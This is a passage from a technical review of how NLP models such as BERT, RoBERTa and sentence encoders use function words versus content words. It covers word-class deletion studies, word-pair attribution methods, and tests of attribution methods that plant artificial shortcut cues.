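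Javorský and colleagues also required in advance that content words should score higher than function words, and they count it as a success that this holds for their scores. The ranking by part of speech is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from a study with no such expectation. The removal test does not depend on this requirement, since a poor ranking would have lowered accuracy as much as random deletion. Deleting the words on a plain stop list would have shown directly how much worse the models perform without function words. The study did not include this test, and Javorský and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their scores with no other indicator of importance.

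### Deleting one word class at a time

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) came closer to that comparison by deleting every word of one class from MultiNLI's training data, its test data or both. The table shows how many points BERT-base's accuracy fell in each case from its normal 83.7 percent. The last column divides the test-only loss by the number of deleted tokens, a calculation that is not in the paper.

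| Deleted class | Training only | Test only | Both | Tokens deleted from test data | Test-only loss per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 9,458 | 0.10 |
| Pronouns | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 20,526 | 0.09 |
| Numbers | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4,233 | 0.48 |
| Determiners | 0.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 32,921 | 0.13 |
| Adjectives | 2.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 23,724 | 0.38 |
| Verbs | 2.3 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 57,914 | 0.17 |
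| Adverbs | 3.5 | 11.3 | 8.1 | 17,639 | 0.64 |
| Nouns | 3.0 | 13.9 | 10.4 | 81,882 | 0.17 |

The training-only column gives the most direct evidence about label shortcuts. A model that saw no determiners during fine-tuning cannot have learned from the labels that "the" or "a" goes with entailment, but it lost only 0.6 points on ordinary text. The model fine-tuned without pronouns lost 0.5. BERT can therefore reach almost the same accuracy without learning any link between articles and labels. Talman and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

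In the test-only column, deleting content words does far more damage than deleting function words, but part of the gap comes from how common each class is. A text contains many more nouns than determiners, so deleting all the nouns does more damage. Per deleted token, removing determiners does almost as much damage as removing nouns and verbs. This doesn't show that "the" is as important as a noun, because the tagger also counts "no", "every" and "all" as determiners, and these few words may account for much of the loss. The per-token rates are also rough, since a second deletion in the same sentence may do less harm than the first.

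Talman and colleagues point out that word frequency alone cannot explain their results. Nouns are about 4.5 times as common as adverbs, yet performance dropped more when the model was fine-tuned without adverbs than without nouns. They take this as evidence that content words matter. But their tagger counts "not" and "never" as adverbs, so the drop may come largely from removing negations, which are usually considered function words. Adverbs like "very" and "quickly" seem less likely to affect the inference label.

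The verb class has the same problem, because it includes auxiliaries such as "is" and "can". No run deleted prepositions alone. They were missing only from the versions of the data that kept selected word classes and dropped everything else.

One version of the data kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This removed 44 percent of the test tokens, including all articles, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation. The model trained on intact text scored 71.8 percent on this version. A model trained and tested without these tokens scored 76.3 percent, a loss of 7.5 points, which is about the same as the loss from removing only verbs and less than the loss from removing nouns. When adverbs were also removed, accuracy after retraining fell another 8.1 points, to 68.2 percent. Removing the 17,639 adverbs, which include "not", therefore lowered accuracy more than removing the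 other 142,135 tokens.

Function words can also be useful when content words are missing. For example, after all nouns were deleted, BERT correctly labelled the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" as a contradiction. Talman and colleagues treat high accuracy on such fragments as a sign of artifacts in the dataset. But a person would probably also guess contradiction here, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were.

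They repeated the test-only deletions with RoBERTa-large on Adversarial NLI (ANLI). Annotators created this dataset in three rounds, trying to write hypotheses that a model would mislabel. The next table compares four word classes.

| Deleted class | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Determiners | 69.5 | 49.4 | 45.0 |
| Pronouns | 69.6 | 49.7 | 45.0 |
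| Verbs | 54.6 | 44.7 | 39.3 |
| Nouns | 43.7 | 36.0 | 32.4 |

In the third round of ANLI, RoBERTa scored close to chance when nouns were removed. Removing determiners or pronouns instead made it slightly better than on intact text in the last two rounds. Talman and colleagues suggest that ANLI's premises are so long that removing these words makes the essential information easier to find. But the gains are under one point on test sets of 1,000 to 1,200 pairs, so they may well be noise.

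The drops in the first round may be misleading too, because the scores for intact text come from the paper that introduced ANLI, not from Talman and colleagues' own training run. The score was 4.3 points lower with 6,826 determiners deleted and 4.2 points lower with 1,751 pronouns deleted. If the deletions caused both drops, it is strange that they are so similar, since almost four times as many determiners were deleted. If the newly trained model was a few points weaker from the start, that would explain the similarity, and the true effect of deleting either class would be smaller.

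### Nouns and verbs in similarity tasks

The same researchers applied the procedure to eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-base in a second study, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022). They give exact scores for nouns and verbs and show the other word classes in heatmaps. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for STS-B, where it gives the correlation with human ratings multiplied by 100.

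| Dataset | Intact text | No nouns, test only | No nouns, both | No verbs, test only | No verbs, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 87.9 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 77.6 | 80.3 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 72.6 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| MRPC | 88.7 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| STS-B | 90.1 | 56.1 | 63.5 | 85.5 | 86.2 |

STS-B depends most on nouns. Deleting them from the test data lowered the score by 34.0 points, and retraining recovered 7.4 of those points. Deleting verbs lowered it by less than 5 points, with or without retraining. The reliance on nouns makes sense for a graded scale, because two captions about different things should get a low score even if their grammar is identical.

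The result was different on QQP, where RoBERTa lost 18.8 points when nouns were removed only at test time, but 7.2 when they were also removed in training. The model fine-tuned without nouns still labelled 84.2 percent of the question pairs correctly, compared with about 63 percent for always answering "not a paraphrase". The remaining verbs, adjectives and question words must therefore contain a good deal of information about the label. It is impossible to tell from these scores how much of that information comes from words like "how" and "what".

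Scores on MRPC changed least, but its test data here had only 408 pairs, so the 3.2 points lost without verbs amount to 13 pairs. Talman and colleagues looked for the cues that remained after nouns were deleted. In 76 percent of the pairs that RoBERTa still labelled correctly, a word in one sentence had a known paraphrase in the other. Many of these pairs share so much wording that the model still has plenty to compare after one word class is removed.

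They also tested whether RoBERTa could guess the missing words, since it was pretrained to fill in masked ones. They masked the first noun of each MRPC sentence, and the pretrained model predicted it correctly 34.1 percent of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact and 14.7 percent when all other nouns were missing. For verbs, the figures were 66.4 and 31.1 percent. The corrupted sentences in the main experiments had no masks to show where words were missing, so filling the gaps would have been harder.

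Still, the result suggests one reason why removing determiners does little harm. A model can presumably guess most articles from the surrounding words more easily than it can guess a noun, so deleting "the" may remove little information. "No" and "every" are harder to recover. If "no" is deleted from "no dogs are barking", the remaining words do not show that the sentence was negative.

### How many bits a word class saves

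*Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) avoids two weaknesses of these experiments by training on the altered text from the start and comparing each word class with an equal number of random words. It measures description length, the number of bits needed to send all of a dataset's labels to someone who already has the sentences.

If a model gives the correct label a probability of one half, sending that label costs 1 bit, and at a probability of one quarter it costs 2 bits. The better the predictions, the shorter the message. The total is:

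L = Σ −log₂ p(correct label | sentences)

The sender first transmits 64 labels, using as many bits as pure guessing would require. The sender and receiver then train the same model on those labels, use it to transmit the next, larger block, and retrain, repeating this until all the labels have been sent. The result therefore reflects both how quickly a model learns and how accurate it becomes. Perez and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples per task and, for each block, the best of ten kinds of model, from fastText to RoBERTa-large. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

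Each word class was tested by replacing its words with a blank and measuring the description length of the labels again. The same was then done with an equal share of randomly chosen words. Suppose the labels take 9,000 bits without words such as "not", "no" and "all", and 8,500 bits without as many random words. The difference of 500 bits would mean these words are more useful than average. A negative difference would mean they are less useful than average, though not necessarily useless.

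Perez and colleagues counted nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers as content words. Their list of logical words has 16 entries, including "all", "every", "no", "not", "some" and "than". The table compares the results for each group with those for random words. A dash marks cases they list as neither positive nor negative.

| Dataset | Content words | Logical words |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | more useful | – |
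| MultiNLI | less useful | much more useful |
| STS-B | more useful | less useful |
| MRPC | less useful | – |
| QQP | – | less useful |

The two inference datasets probably differ because negations are rarer in SNLI than in MultiNLI, so masking them affects fewer pairs. Logical words were also especially useful in the second and third rounds of ANLI.

Perez and colleagues found that MultiNLI labels were easier to predict from text without its content words than from text with the same number of words removed regardless of type. Logical words such as "not" probably explain this. The tagger they used normally treats "not" as a particle, so it most likely stayed in the text when the adverbs were removed. The result seems to contradict Talman and colleagues, whose model kept 76.3 percent accuracy with content words alone, but they never tested a model on function words alone.

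They also found that nouns were less useful than random words on the inference tasks, although Talman and colleagues found that deleting nouns reduced performance more than deleting any other word class. These findings are compatible because nouns are so numerous that they matter a great deal as a group, even though the average noun contributes less than the average adverb or adjective. The losses per 1,000 tokens in the first Talman study also fit this explanation.

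Most other function words did not stand out. Prepositions were unimportant on every GLUE task. Causal words such as "because", "since" and "therefore" were no more useful than random words on any dataset and less useful on SNLI, even though "because" is one of the strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis in that dataset. A word that predicts a label very well can still save few bits if other words would save as many.

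These figures describe the datasets more than any particular model. They show that "not" and "no" contain information about the MultiNLI labels, but a fine-tuned BERT might use that information poorly or not at all. They also don't distinguish artifacts from meaning. "Nobody" shortens the message just as much whether it really contradicts the premise or crowdworkers liked to use it in false sentences.

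### What a deletion test can show

Perez and colleagues also object to test-time deletion because the input is unfamiliar to the model. This effect can be large. When Javorský and colleagues deleted the whole premise and left the hypothesis intact, their inference model scored 42.8 percent on SNLI, while classifiers trained on hypotheses alone reach 67 to 69 percent. Their model had never learned to work without a premise, so its score understates how much information the hypothesis contains.

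The same effect probably inflates the measured loss from deleting determiners. BERT lost 4.4 points on MultiNLI when they were missing only at test time and 2.4 when they were also missing in training. Training without determiners thus removed nearly half of the loss, compared with about a quarter for nouns and verbs. Yang and colleagues' blocking experiment also suggests that the 4.4-point loss is an overestimate.

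Retraining introduces the opposite problem. A model that has never seen a determiner during fine-tuning may learn to use cues that the original model underused. The 2.4 points would then measure only the information that the rest of the pair can't replace, which may be much less than the original model got from determiners. On QQP, retraining recovered more than half of the loss from removing nouns, but that doesn't mean RoBERTa normally makes little use of the nouns in a question.

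Both kinds of test measure the net change in accuracy, so gains and losses can cancel out. If articles led a model to the right answer in 3 percent of pairs and to the wrong one in another 3 percent, deleting them could leave its accuracy unchanged even though it had relied on them in 6 percent of pairs. Counting the changed predictions would reveal this, but none of the three deletion studies reports these counts by word class.

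A small drop in performance can also mean that the model never learned to use function words properly. BERT, for example, did much worse than people on Kim and colleagues' preposition pairs, and a model that often misses the difference between "with" and "without" will not lose much when both are removed.

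## Which words drive similarity scores in sentence encoders

The deletion results on STS-B, QQP and MRPC come from models that read both sentences at once. A sentence encoder converts each sentence separately into a single vector, so a search engine can compute its documents' vectors in advance and compare them with the vector of each new query.

Both sentences pass through the same network, which is why researchers also speak of Siamese encoders. The network produces one vector per token. A pooling step then reduces these to one sentence vector, usually by averaging them or by keeping only the vector at the classification marker. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two sentence vectors:

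cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies the matching values of the two vectors and adds up the results, and |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In this design, no word can attend to a word in the other sentence, so the vector of a sentence containing "not" must itself capture the effect of "not". How well an encoder learns this depends on its training data. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, note that the original Sentence-BERT learned from inference data, which used entailed pairs as examples of similar sentences. Later encoders learned from more than a billion pairs collected from the web, including Reddit conversations and duplicate questions.

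### Why the credit belongs to pairs of words

Giving each word a single attribution score makes little sense for similarity. "Coffee" raises the similarity score if the other sentence mentions coffee or tea, but not if the other sentence is about football, so the contribution belongs to a pair of words, one from each sentence.

For an encoder that averages its output vectors, the dot product already splits into such pairs. With m tokens in one sentence and n in the other:

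u · v = (1/mn) × Σ uᵢ · vⱼ

This split is exact, but each output vector already contains information from its whole sentence, so the scores can miss the effect of individual words. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) shows this in S-MPNet, a sentence encoder built on a relative of BERT. At the output, 95 percent of its pair scores were positive. In an example where "poorly" reverses the meaning of one sentence, the output scores missed the word's effect entirely. At layer 11, 38 percent of the scores were negative, and "poorly" lowered the similarity, as it should.

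### Integrated Jacobians

To get scores for earlier layers, Möller and colleagues extended integrated gradients to two inputs. Each value in a sentence vector has its own gradient, and the table of all these gradients is called the Jacobian. The method averages the Jacobian along a straight line from a reference input, made up of padding tokens, to the real sentence. It does this for both sentences and gives each pair of input values the score:

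Aᵢⱼ = (a − rₐ)ᵢ × (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ × (b − r_b)ⱼ

Here a and b are the two inputs, rₐ and r_b are their references, and Jₐ and J_b are the averaged Jacobians. Summing the scores for all the values that belong to a pair of tokens gives one score for that pair.

The calculation multiplies each word's distance from the reference by the averaged Jacobian to get the word's contribution vector. These vectors add up to the sentence vector. The score of a word pair is the dot product of the two words' contribution vectors.

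Suppose an encoder's sentence vectors have only two values. In "The dog barks", the contribution vectors are (0.1, 0) for "the", (0.6, 0.1) for "dog" and (0.1, 0.5) for "barks", which add up to (0.8, 0.6). In "No dog barks", "dog" and "barks" have the same vectors as before and "no" has (0, −0.2), so the sentence vector is (0.7, 0.4). The word-pair matrix is:

| | no | dog | barks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
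| the | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| dog | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| barks | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Total | −0.12 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The nine scores add up to 0.80, the dot product of the two sentence vectors. The four pairs of content words contribute 0.85, and "no" subtracts 0.12. Comparing "The dog barks" with itself would give 1.00, so replacing "the" with "no" lowers this encoder's score by only a fifth, although the two sentences contradict each other.

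The loss is even smaller with cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. "No" mainly shortens the second sentence vector and barely changes its direction. The cosine of the two vectors is 0.99. A word can therefore have a clearly negative attribution in the dot product but almost no effect on the score that a search engine would use.

For their exact attribution method, Möller and colleagues had to replace the cosine with the dot product. They also shifted all sentence vectors so that the reference has a vector of zeros, then fine-tuned the adjusted encoders on STS-B. The adjusted S-MPNet's cosine scores had a correlation with human ratings of 85.9 (multiplied by 100), compared with 87.6 for the ordinary version. Its dot-product scores, which the attributions explain, had a correlation of 82.6. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025),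 Möller and colleagues published an approximate method in 2024 that works on unmodified encoders and agrees sufficiently with the exact one.

Möller and colleagues call their scores provably correct because the scores add up to the model's prediction. This guarantees the total but not how it is divided among pairs. Moving 0.1 from "dog"–"dog" to "the"–"dog" in the matrix above would leave the total at 0.80. The division depends on the reference and the path, and Möller and colleagues describe their choice of reference as arbitrary.

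The exact method also works best in layers far from the input words. For S-MPNet, 50 steps along the path were enough at layer 9, where the sum of the scores was off by about 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps, and the scores for earlier layers had not begun to converge after 2,500. The scores for this encoder therefore describe positions in its upper layers rather than the original words, as in Du and colleagues' study of inference. The difficulty varies between models, since an encoder based on RoBERTa had an error of only about 0.01 at the input.

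Across 1,000 test pairs from STS-B, the 5 percent of token pairs with the largest scores added up to an average of 77 percent of S-MPNet's prediction, but the standard deviation was 133 points because large positive and negative scores often cancelled out. At least 78 percent of all token pairs were needed to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. If half of the tokens in each sentence are content words, only a quarter of the pairs join two content words. Most of the pairs needed for an accurate total would then include a function word, a punctuation mark or a marker, so these pairs matter collectively even though each may contribute very little.

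### Passing relevance back through the layers

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) used a different method, BiLRP, to attribute similarity scores to word pairs. BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output value back one layer at a time and gives each unit a share proportional to its contribution. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 0.8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2.

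BiLRP repeats this for every value in the sentence vector, on both sentences. For each value, it multiplies the relevance of each word in one sentence by that of each word in the other, then adds up the products over all the values. Each word pair's score is again a dot product of two contribution vectors, though LRP computes those vectors differently. With 768 values, one sentence pair takes 1,536 backward passes, which took around two minutes on the graphics card that Vasileiou and Eberle used.

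The BiLRP analysis treats the attention weights as fixed numbers to keep the total relevance constant from layer to layer. This could hide part of what function words do. If "not" works partly by changing which words the other words attend to, the BiLRP scores leave that effect out.

Vasileiou and Eberle tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer. They fine-tuned BERT to count the nouns that two STS-B sentences have in common, and its predictions correlated with the true counts at 0.89 on test pairs. The word pairs that should matter in this task are the matching nouns. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to this correct answer, compared with 0.62 for a method based on second derivatives and 0.67 for comparing the token vectors directly. This is good evidence that BiLRP can find nouns when a model relies on them. A model trained to count matching prepositions would have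 been a better test of whether BiLRP can find function words.

### Results by part of speech

Vasileiou and Eberle added up the scores by part of speech for the 1,379 pairs in the STS-B test set. The table gives each encoder's correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the combinations that contributed most.

| Encoder | Fine-tuned for similarity | Correlation | Strongest combinations |
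|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, classification marker | no | 20.3 | noun–noun, noun–verb, noun–separator |
| BERT, average of all tokens | no | 47.3 | separator–separator, noun–noun, noun–verb |
| Sentence-BERT, average of all tokens | yes | 84.7 | noun–noun, noun–separator, noun–verb |

Determiners and pronouns do not appear among the strongest combinations for any of the three encoders. In Sentence-BERT, verb–verb and noun–adjective pairs also contributed considerably. Vasileiou and Eberle conclude that an encoder can solve the task quite well with a small set of combinations. But the same three combinations rank highest in the least accurate encoder and the most accurate one. Relying on nouns is therefore not enough to make an encoder accurate, and accuracy probably depends more on which nouns the encoder treats as similar.

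These are sums, so they favor common word classes such as nouns, as the deletion tests did. Möller and colleagues instead looked at which parts of speech were most common among the highest-scoring word pairs. They also found a preference for nouns and verbs, but concluded that accurate predictions need most parts of speech.

Determiners mattered more in German. When Vasileiou and Eberle tested BERT models without similarity fine-tuning on machine-translated STS-B pairs, matching determiners, such as "eine" in both sentences, contributed a considerable part of the similarity between German sentences. They suggest this is because German determiners can express quantity as well as definiteness. German articles also change with the gender and case of the noun, so matching articles may give the model information about the nouns that follow.

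### Changing one word at a time

Nikolaev and Padó used regression instead of attribution methods. They generated 256 sentences such as "The cat quickly vanishes." by combining two articles, eight nouns, two adverbs, four verbs and two punctuation marks, and computed the cosine similarity of all 32,640 pairs. The regression estimated how much the similarity rises when two sentences share a given element. The table gives this increase, measured in standard deviations, for two sentence encoders and for ordinary BERT with averaged token vectors.

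| Shared element | MPNet encoder | DistilRoBERTa encoder | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article ("the" or "a") | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Punctuation (full stop or exclamation mark) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Adverb | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Verb | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Subject noun | 2.26 | 2.40 | 1.27 |

For the MPNet encoder, sharing the subject matters about 32 times as much to the similarity score as sharing the article. This is the clearest measurement of how little an article counts in a sentence encoder, and it requires no reference input or propagation rule. The low figure for articles is appropriate because "The cat vanishes" and "A cat vanishes" mean nearly the same thing. The figure for punctuation is harder to justify because it is close to the figure for "quickly" and "slowly".

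Articles and punctuation have much more influence in ordinary BERT than in the sentence encoders, partly because averaging gives every token the same weight. When Nikolaev and Padó left the special tokens out of BERT's average, punctuation and other undesired effects dominated the sentence vectors. Similarity training may well have taught the encoders to ignore articles, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because the BERT model was the large version and the encoders started from other pretrained models.

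The advantage of nouns over verbs may partly reflect the choice of words. The nouns range from "cat" to "planet" and "rain", so two different subjects can differ greatly in meaning. Nikolaev and Padó chose common, concrete nouns to limit this problem, and the results were stable when they repeated the tests with other words. The gap was much smaller in longer sentences with three verbs and three objects each, where the coefficients for the MPNet encoder were 0.93 for noun overlap and 0.78 for verb overlap.

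### Different meanings, similar scores

An encoder that matches nouns well can still fail to distinguish who did what to whom. Nikolaev and Padó also compared sentences such as "The cat quickly chases the dog" with versions in which the subject and object were different, the same or swapped. For the MPNet encoder, sharing both the subject and the object raised similarity by 2.98 standard deviations, compared with sentences that shared neither noun. Using the same two nouns in swapped positions raised it by 2.85, so the encoder treats "The dog quickly chases the cat" as almost the same sentence as the original.

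One would expect a similar result for "He thanked her" and "She thanked him", where the same two people exchange roles, but this extrapolates from nouns, and there is little direct evidence on pronouns in sentence encoders. Few studies measure articles and pronouns for both inference and similarity with one method. The closest study is by Javorský and colleagues, and pronouns scored high and articles low in both of their models. But a model that relies on a pronoun may still fail to distinguish "he" from "she". *An attribution method for classification tasks in Siamese models* (2024), a thesis, extends integrated Jacobians to inference, so this method can also be used to compare the two tasks.

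The evidence on negation is mixed. In one example from Möller and colleagues, S-MPNet correctly connected "not" and "good" in one sentence about coffee with "bad" in the other, and gave the two sentences a similarity score of 0.82. An encoder can therefore match a negated phrase to a single word with the same meaning, at least in a simple case.

The difficulty is more likely to appear when two sentences differ only by the word "not". Vasileiou and Eberle found that three encoders were less accurate on biomedical sentence pairs with low true similarity than on pairs with high similarity. They suggest that matching related words works when two texts agree, but that recognising a difference may require handling negation. Their analysis does not isolate negated sentences, and the lower accuracy could have other causes. For instance, cosines between BERT's averaged vectors tend to be high even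 for unrelated texts.

The training data do little to teach an encoder to distinguish sentences that differ only in function words. Perez and colleagues found that logical words such as "not" and "all" were less useful than random words for predicting STS-B ratings. In duplicate questions from the web, the wording around the topic often varies while the meaning stays the same, which would also teach an encoder to give function words little weight. Inference data should help more because they contain contradictions that share many words with the premise.

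The MPNet encoder underweights some content words as well as function words. According to the coefficients in the table above, changing both the verb and the adverb lowers its similarity score by 1.07 standard deviations, while changing the subject lowers it by 2.26. So on average, it scores pairs like "The star quickly appears" and "The star slowly vanishes" as more similar than pairs like "The star quickly appears" and "The planet quickly appears". The encoder gives much more weight to what a sentence is about than to what it claims, which would also lead it to underweight "not". This may suit a user searching for articles about a star, but it is a serious fault in a system that uses the score to check whether a summary agrees with its source.

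### Large language models as encoders

Engineers now also use large language models to produce sentence vectors. A common method, described in *DySem* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026), places the sentence in a prompt asking for its meaning in one word and takes the vector at the last position. With Llama 3.1 8B, this reached a correlation of 72.7 on STS-B, compared with 77.0 for the much smaller Sentence-BERT. *DySem* raised Llama's score to 81.8 without further training, mainly by using a different internal vector and keeping only the roughly 1,000 of its 4,096 values that stayed most active across translations of the sentence. Such a filter might preserve negation, which every language expresses, better than articles, which many languages lack.

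Benchmark scores like these do not show which words an encoder uses, and word-pair attributions for such models are still rare. Vasileiou and Eberle included one encoder built on a GPT-style model, SGPT. In the biomedical sentence pairs that SGPT scored as most similar, the five strongest word pairs included "regulated"–"of" and "of"–"cervical", while the top five for Sentence-BERT and BERT contained no prepositions except "up". The list comes from only about 25 sentence pairs, so it is weak evidence that GPT-style encoders rely more on function words.

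## Testing attribution methods with planted shortcuts

In most attribution studies of inference and similarity, researchers cannot check the scores because nobody knows which words the model used. Vasileiou and Eberle avoided this problem by training BERT to count shared nouns, a task in which they knew which words mattered. Researchers can apply the same idea to label cues by planting a shortcut. They add a cue to some training examples so that it predicts their label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it first.

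Researchers need to confirm that the model uses the cue, because if the rest of the text also predicts the label, the model may ignore the cue, and a low attribution score for it would be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by assigning the labels at random before they add the cue. With two labels, a model that ignores the cue would then be right only half the time on average, so a model with accuracy far above 50 percent must be using it.

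### A quotation mark that means "entailment"

Du and colleagues planted a cue in the MultiNLI training data. They put a double quotation mark, in a form rare in the corpus, before the hypothesis in 10 percent of the entailment examples, or about 13,000 pairs. After fine-tuning DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on this data, they added the mark to every hypothesis in the MultiNLI hard set, and the model answered "entailment" every time. On ordinary MultiNLI pairs it scored 81.96 percent, compared with 82.37 percent for a model trained without the planted mark, so a standard test would hardly have revealed the problem.

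This shows that a meaningless token can determine a model's decisions on sentence pairs, but not that ordinary articles do so in unaltered data. The mark hardly ever appeared with a label other than "entailment" in training, so a model that answered "entailment" whenever it saw the mark was almost never wrong. Training would discourage a model from answering "contradiction" whenever it saw "the", because that answer would be wrong more often than right. The mark is more like "nobody" in SNLI, which is rare but almost always comes with the same label.

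The hard set also made it easier for the mark to determine the model's predictions. It contains pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so few of its hypotheses are likely to have a strong cue pointing to the correct label. The result does not show whether the mark would also override a word like "nobody".

Du and colleagues take the result as evidence that such models rely exclusively on simple features with a high LMI. But the model labelled about four fifths of the unmarked pairs correctly, so it must have used other information when the mark was absent.

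The main text of the paper does not report how integrated gradients scored the planted mark, so the experiment tests the model but not the attribution method. LTGR, the training method Du and colleagues propose, provides some indirect evidence. It uses the attribution scores to identify shortcut examples and softens the target probabilities for them. LTGR raised accuracy from 0 to 30.45 percent on marked contradictions and from 0 to 17.53 percent on marked neutral pairs. However, softening may help even when the scores are wrong. When Du and colleagues shuffled the shortcut scores among the ordinary MultiNLI examples, BERT's accuracy on HANS still rose from 52.2 to 55.3 percent, though its accuracy on the hard set fell.

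### Articles as the planted cue

Zhou and colleagues used articles as the cue. They gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Their model, a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer, reached over 97 percent accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles. Yet only 8.6 percent of its attention went to them, barely more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. Over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3 percent of the attention.

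In another version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 percent of the attention on average. The uninformative ones received about 12.6 percent, calculated by subtraction from the published figures, so attention did not distinguish the articles the model needed from those it had to ignore.

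One likely reason is that an LSTM passes information between neighbouring words. In "the beer", the vector at "beer" can record which article precedes it, so the model can use the article without attending to its position. The same can happen in BERT. Jang and colleagues' attention counts could therefore understate a model's use of articles as easily as overstate it.

Zhou and colleagues had more success with rationale models, which first select some of the words and then classify the text from that selection alone. In nine of ten settings, the selected words matched the articles almost as well as the size of the selection allowed. In the version with uninformative articles, the models still selected almost only articles, but some were the wrong ones. However, these models had to be built for the purpose, so their success doesn't help a researcher explain an ordinary fine-tuned BERT.

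### Small choices, large differences

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran the most systematic test of attribution methods on BERT. They used two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and added artificial tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that were new to the model's vocabulary. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

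- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" alone determines the label.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The extra examples were texts from a random sample of the original data, with the tokens inserted at random positions and the labels set by the rule. They made each dataset 20 percent larger. On test sets in which every example followed the planted rule, BERT scored at least 99.7 percent when trained on the enlarged datasets, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent. The model therefore used the tokens and needed them to score well.

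The table gives the precision of several methods on BERT. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear at the top of a method's ranking. When there is only one planted token, it is how often the method ranks that token first. Each range covers the three datasets.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
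| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they combine the values for a word into one score. In a mean, positive and negative values can cancel out. The L2 norm ignores the signs, but it was much better at finding the cue.

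For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline mattered a lot. The table's results for the mask baseline use the model's output before it is converted into a probability. With probabilities and 1,000 steps, precision on the single token fell to between 0.28 and 0.80. Taking more steps hardly helped. With a zero baseline, 1,000 steps gave the same precision as multiplying the ordinary gradient by the word's vector, which takes one step.

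LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. Its precision on single tokens was between 0.67 and 0.91 with 100 altered texts and at least 0.98 with 3,000. Of these methods, LIME is the closest to the Shapley values that Chen and colleagues used, since both measure how the output changes when words are missing. LIME's results suggest that such methods can find a single decisive word but are less dependable when the output depends on a combination of two words, as it usually does in inference.

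A method that works on one model may fail on another. On an LSTM, the gradient's L2 norm had a precision of only about 0.5 for the two-token shortcuts, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline did much better than on BERT. The results are therefore hard to apply to the MultiNLI study by Du and colleagues. They combined a zero baseline, which did badly on BERT, with the L2 norm, which did well with ordinary gradients. They also traced the scores back only through an LSTM on top of BERT. Bastings and colleagues did not test this combination, so their results do not show whether those attribution scores are accurate.

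The planted-shortcut tests also included no sentence pairs or function words. BERT learned nothing about the planted token "#0" in pretraining, whereas its vector for "the" reflects a huge number of uses. Each planted token or pair fully determined the label, so the correct ranking was clear. In a real inference pair, "not" may be one of several words that jointly support the answer, and there may be no single correct ranking. All the figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little.

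### Cues nobody suspects and false alarms

These tests measure whether a method highlights a cue that the researcher already has in mind. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help people who don't know which cue to look for. They used only images. In one task, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children below the age of puberty so that a model would learn to judge age from the tag. In another, models identified dog breeds.

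In a user study, 200 people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model that classifies dog breeds. Without explanations, the median rating for models that relied on a planted cue was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, it was 3, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when participants knew about possible cues in advance and the explanation came from a method that tests for a concept the user has named.

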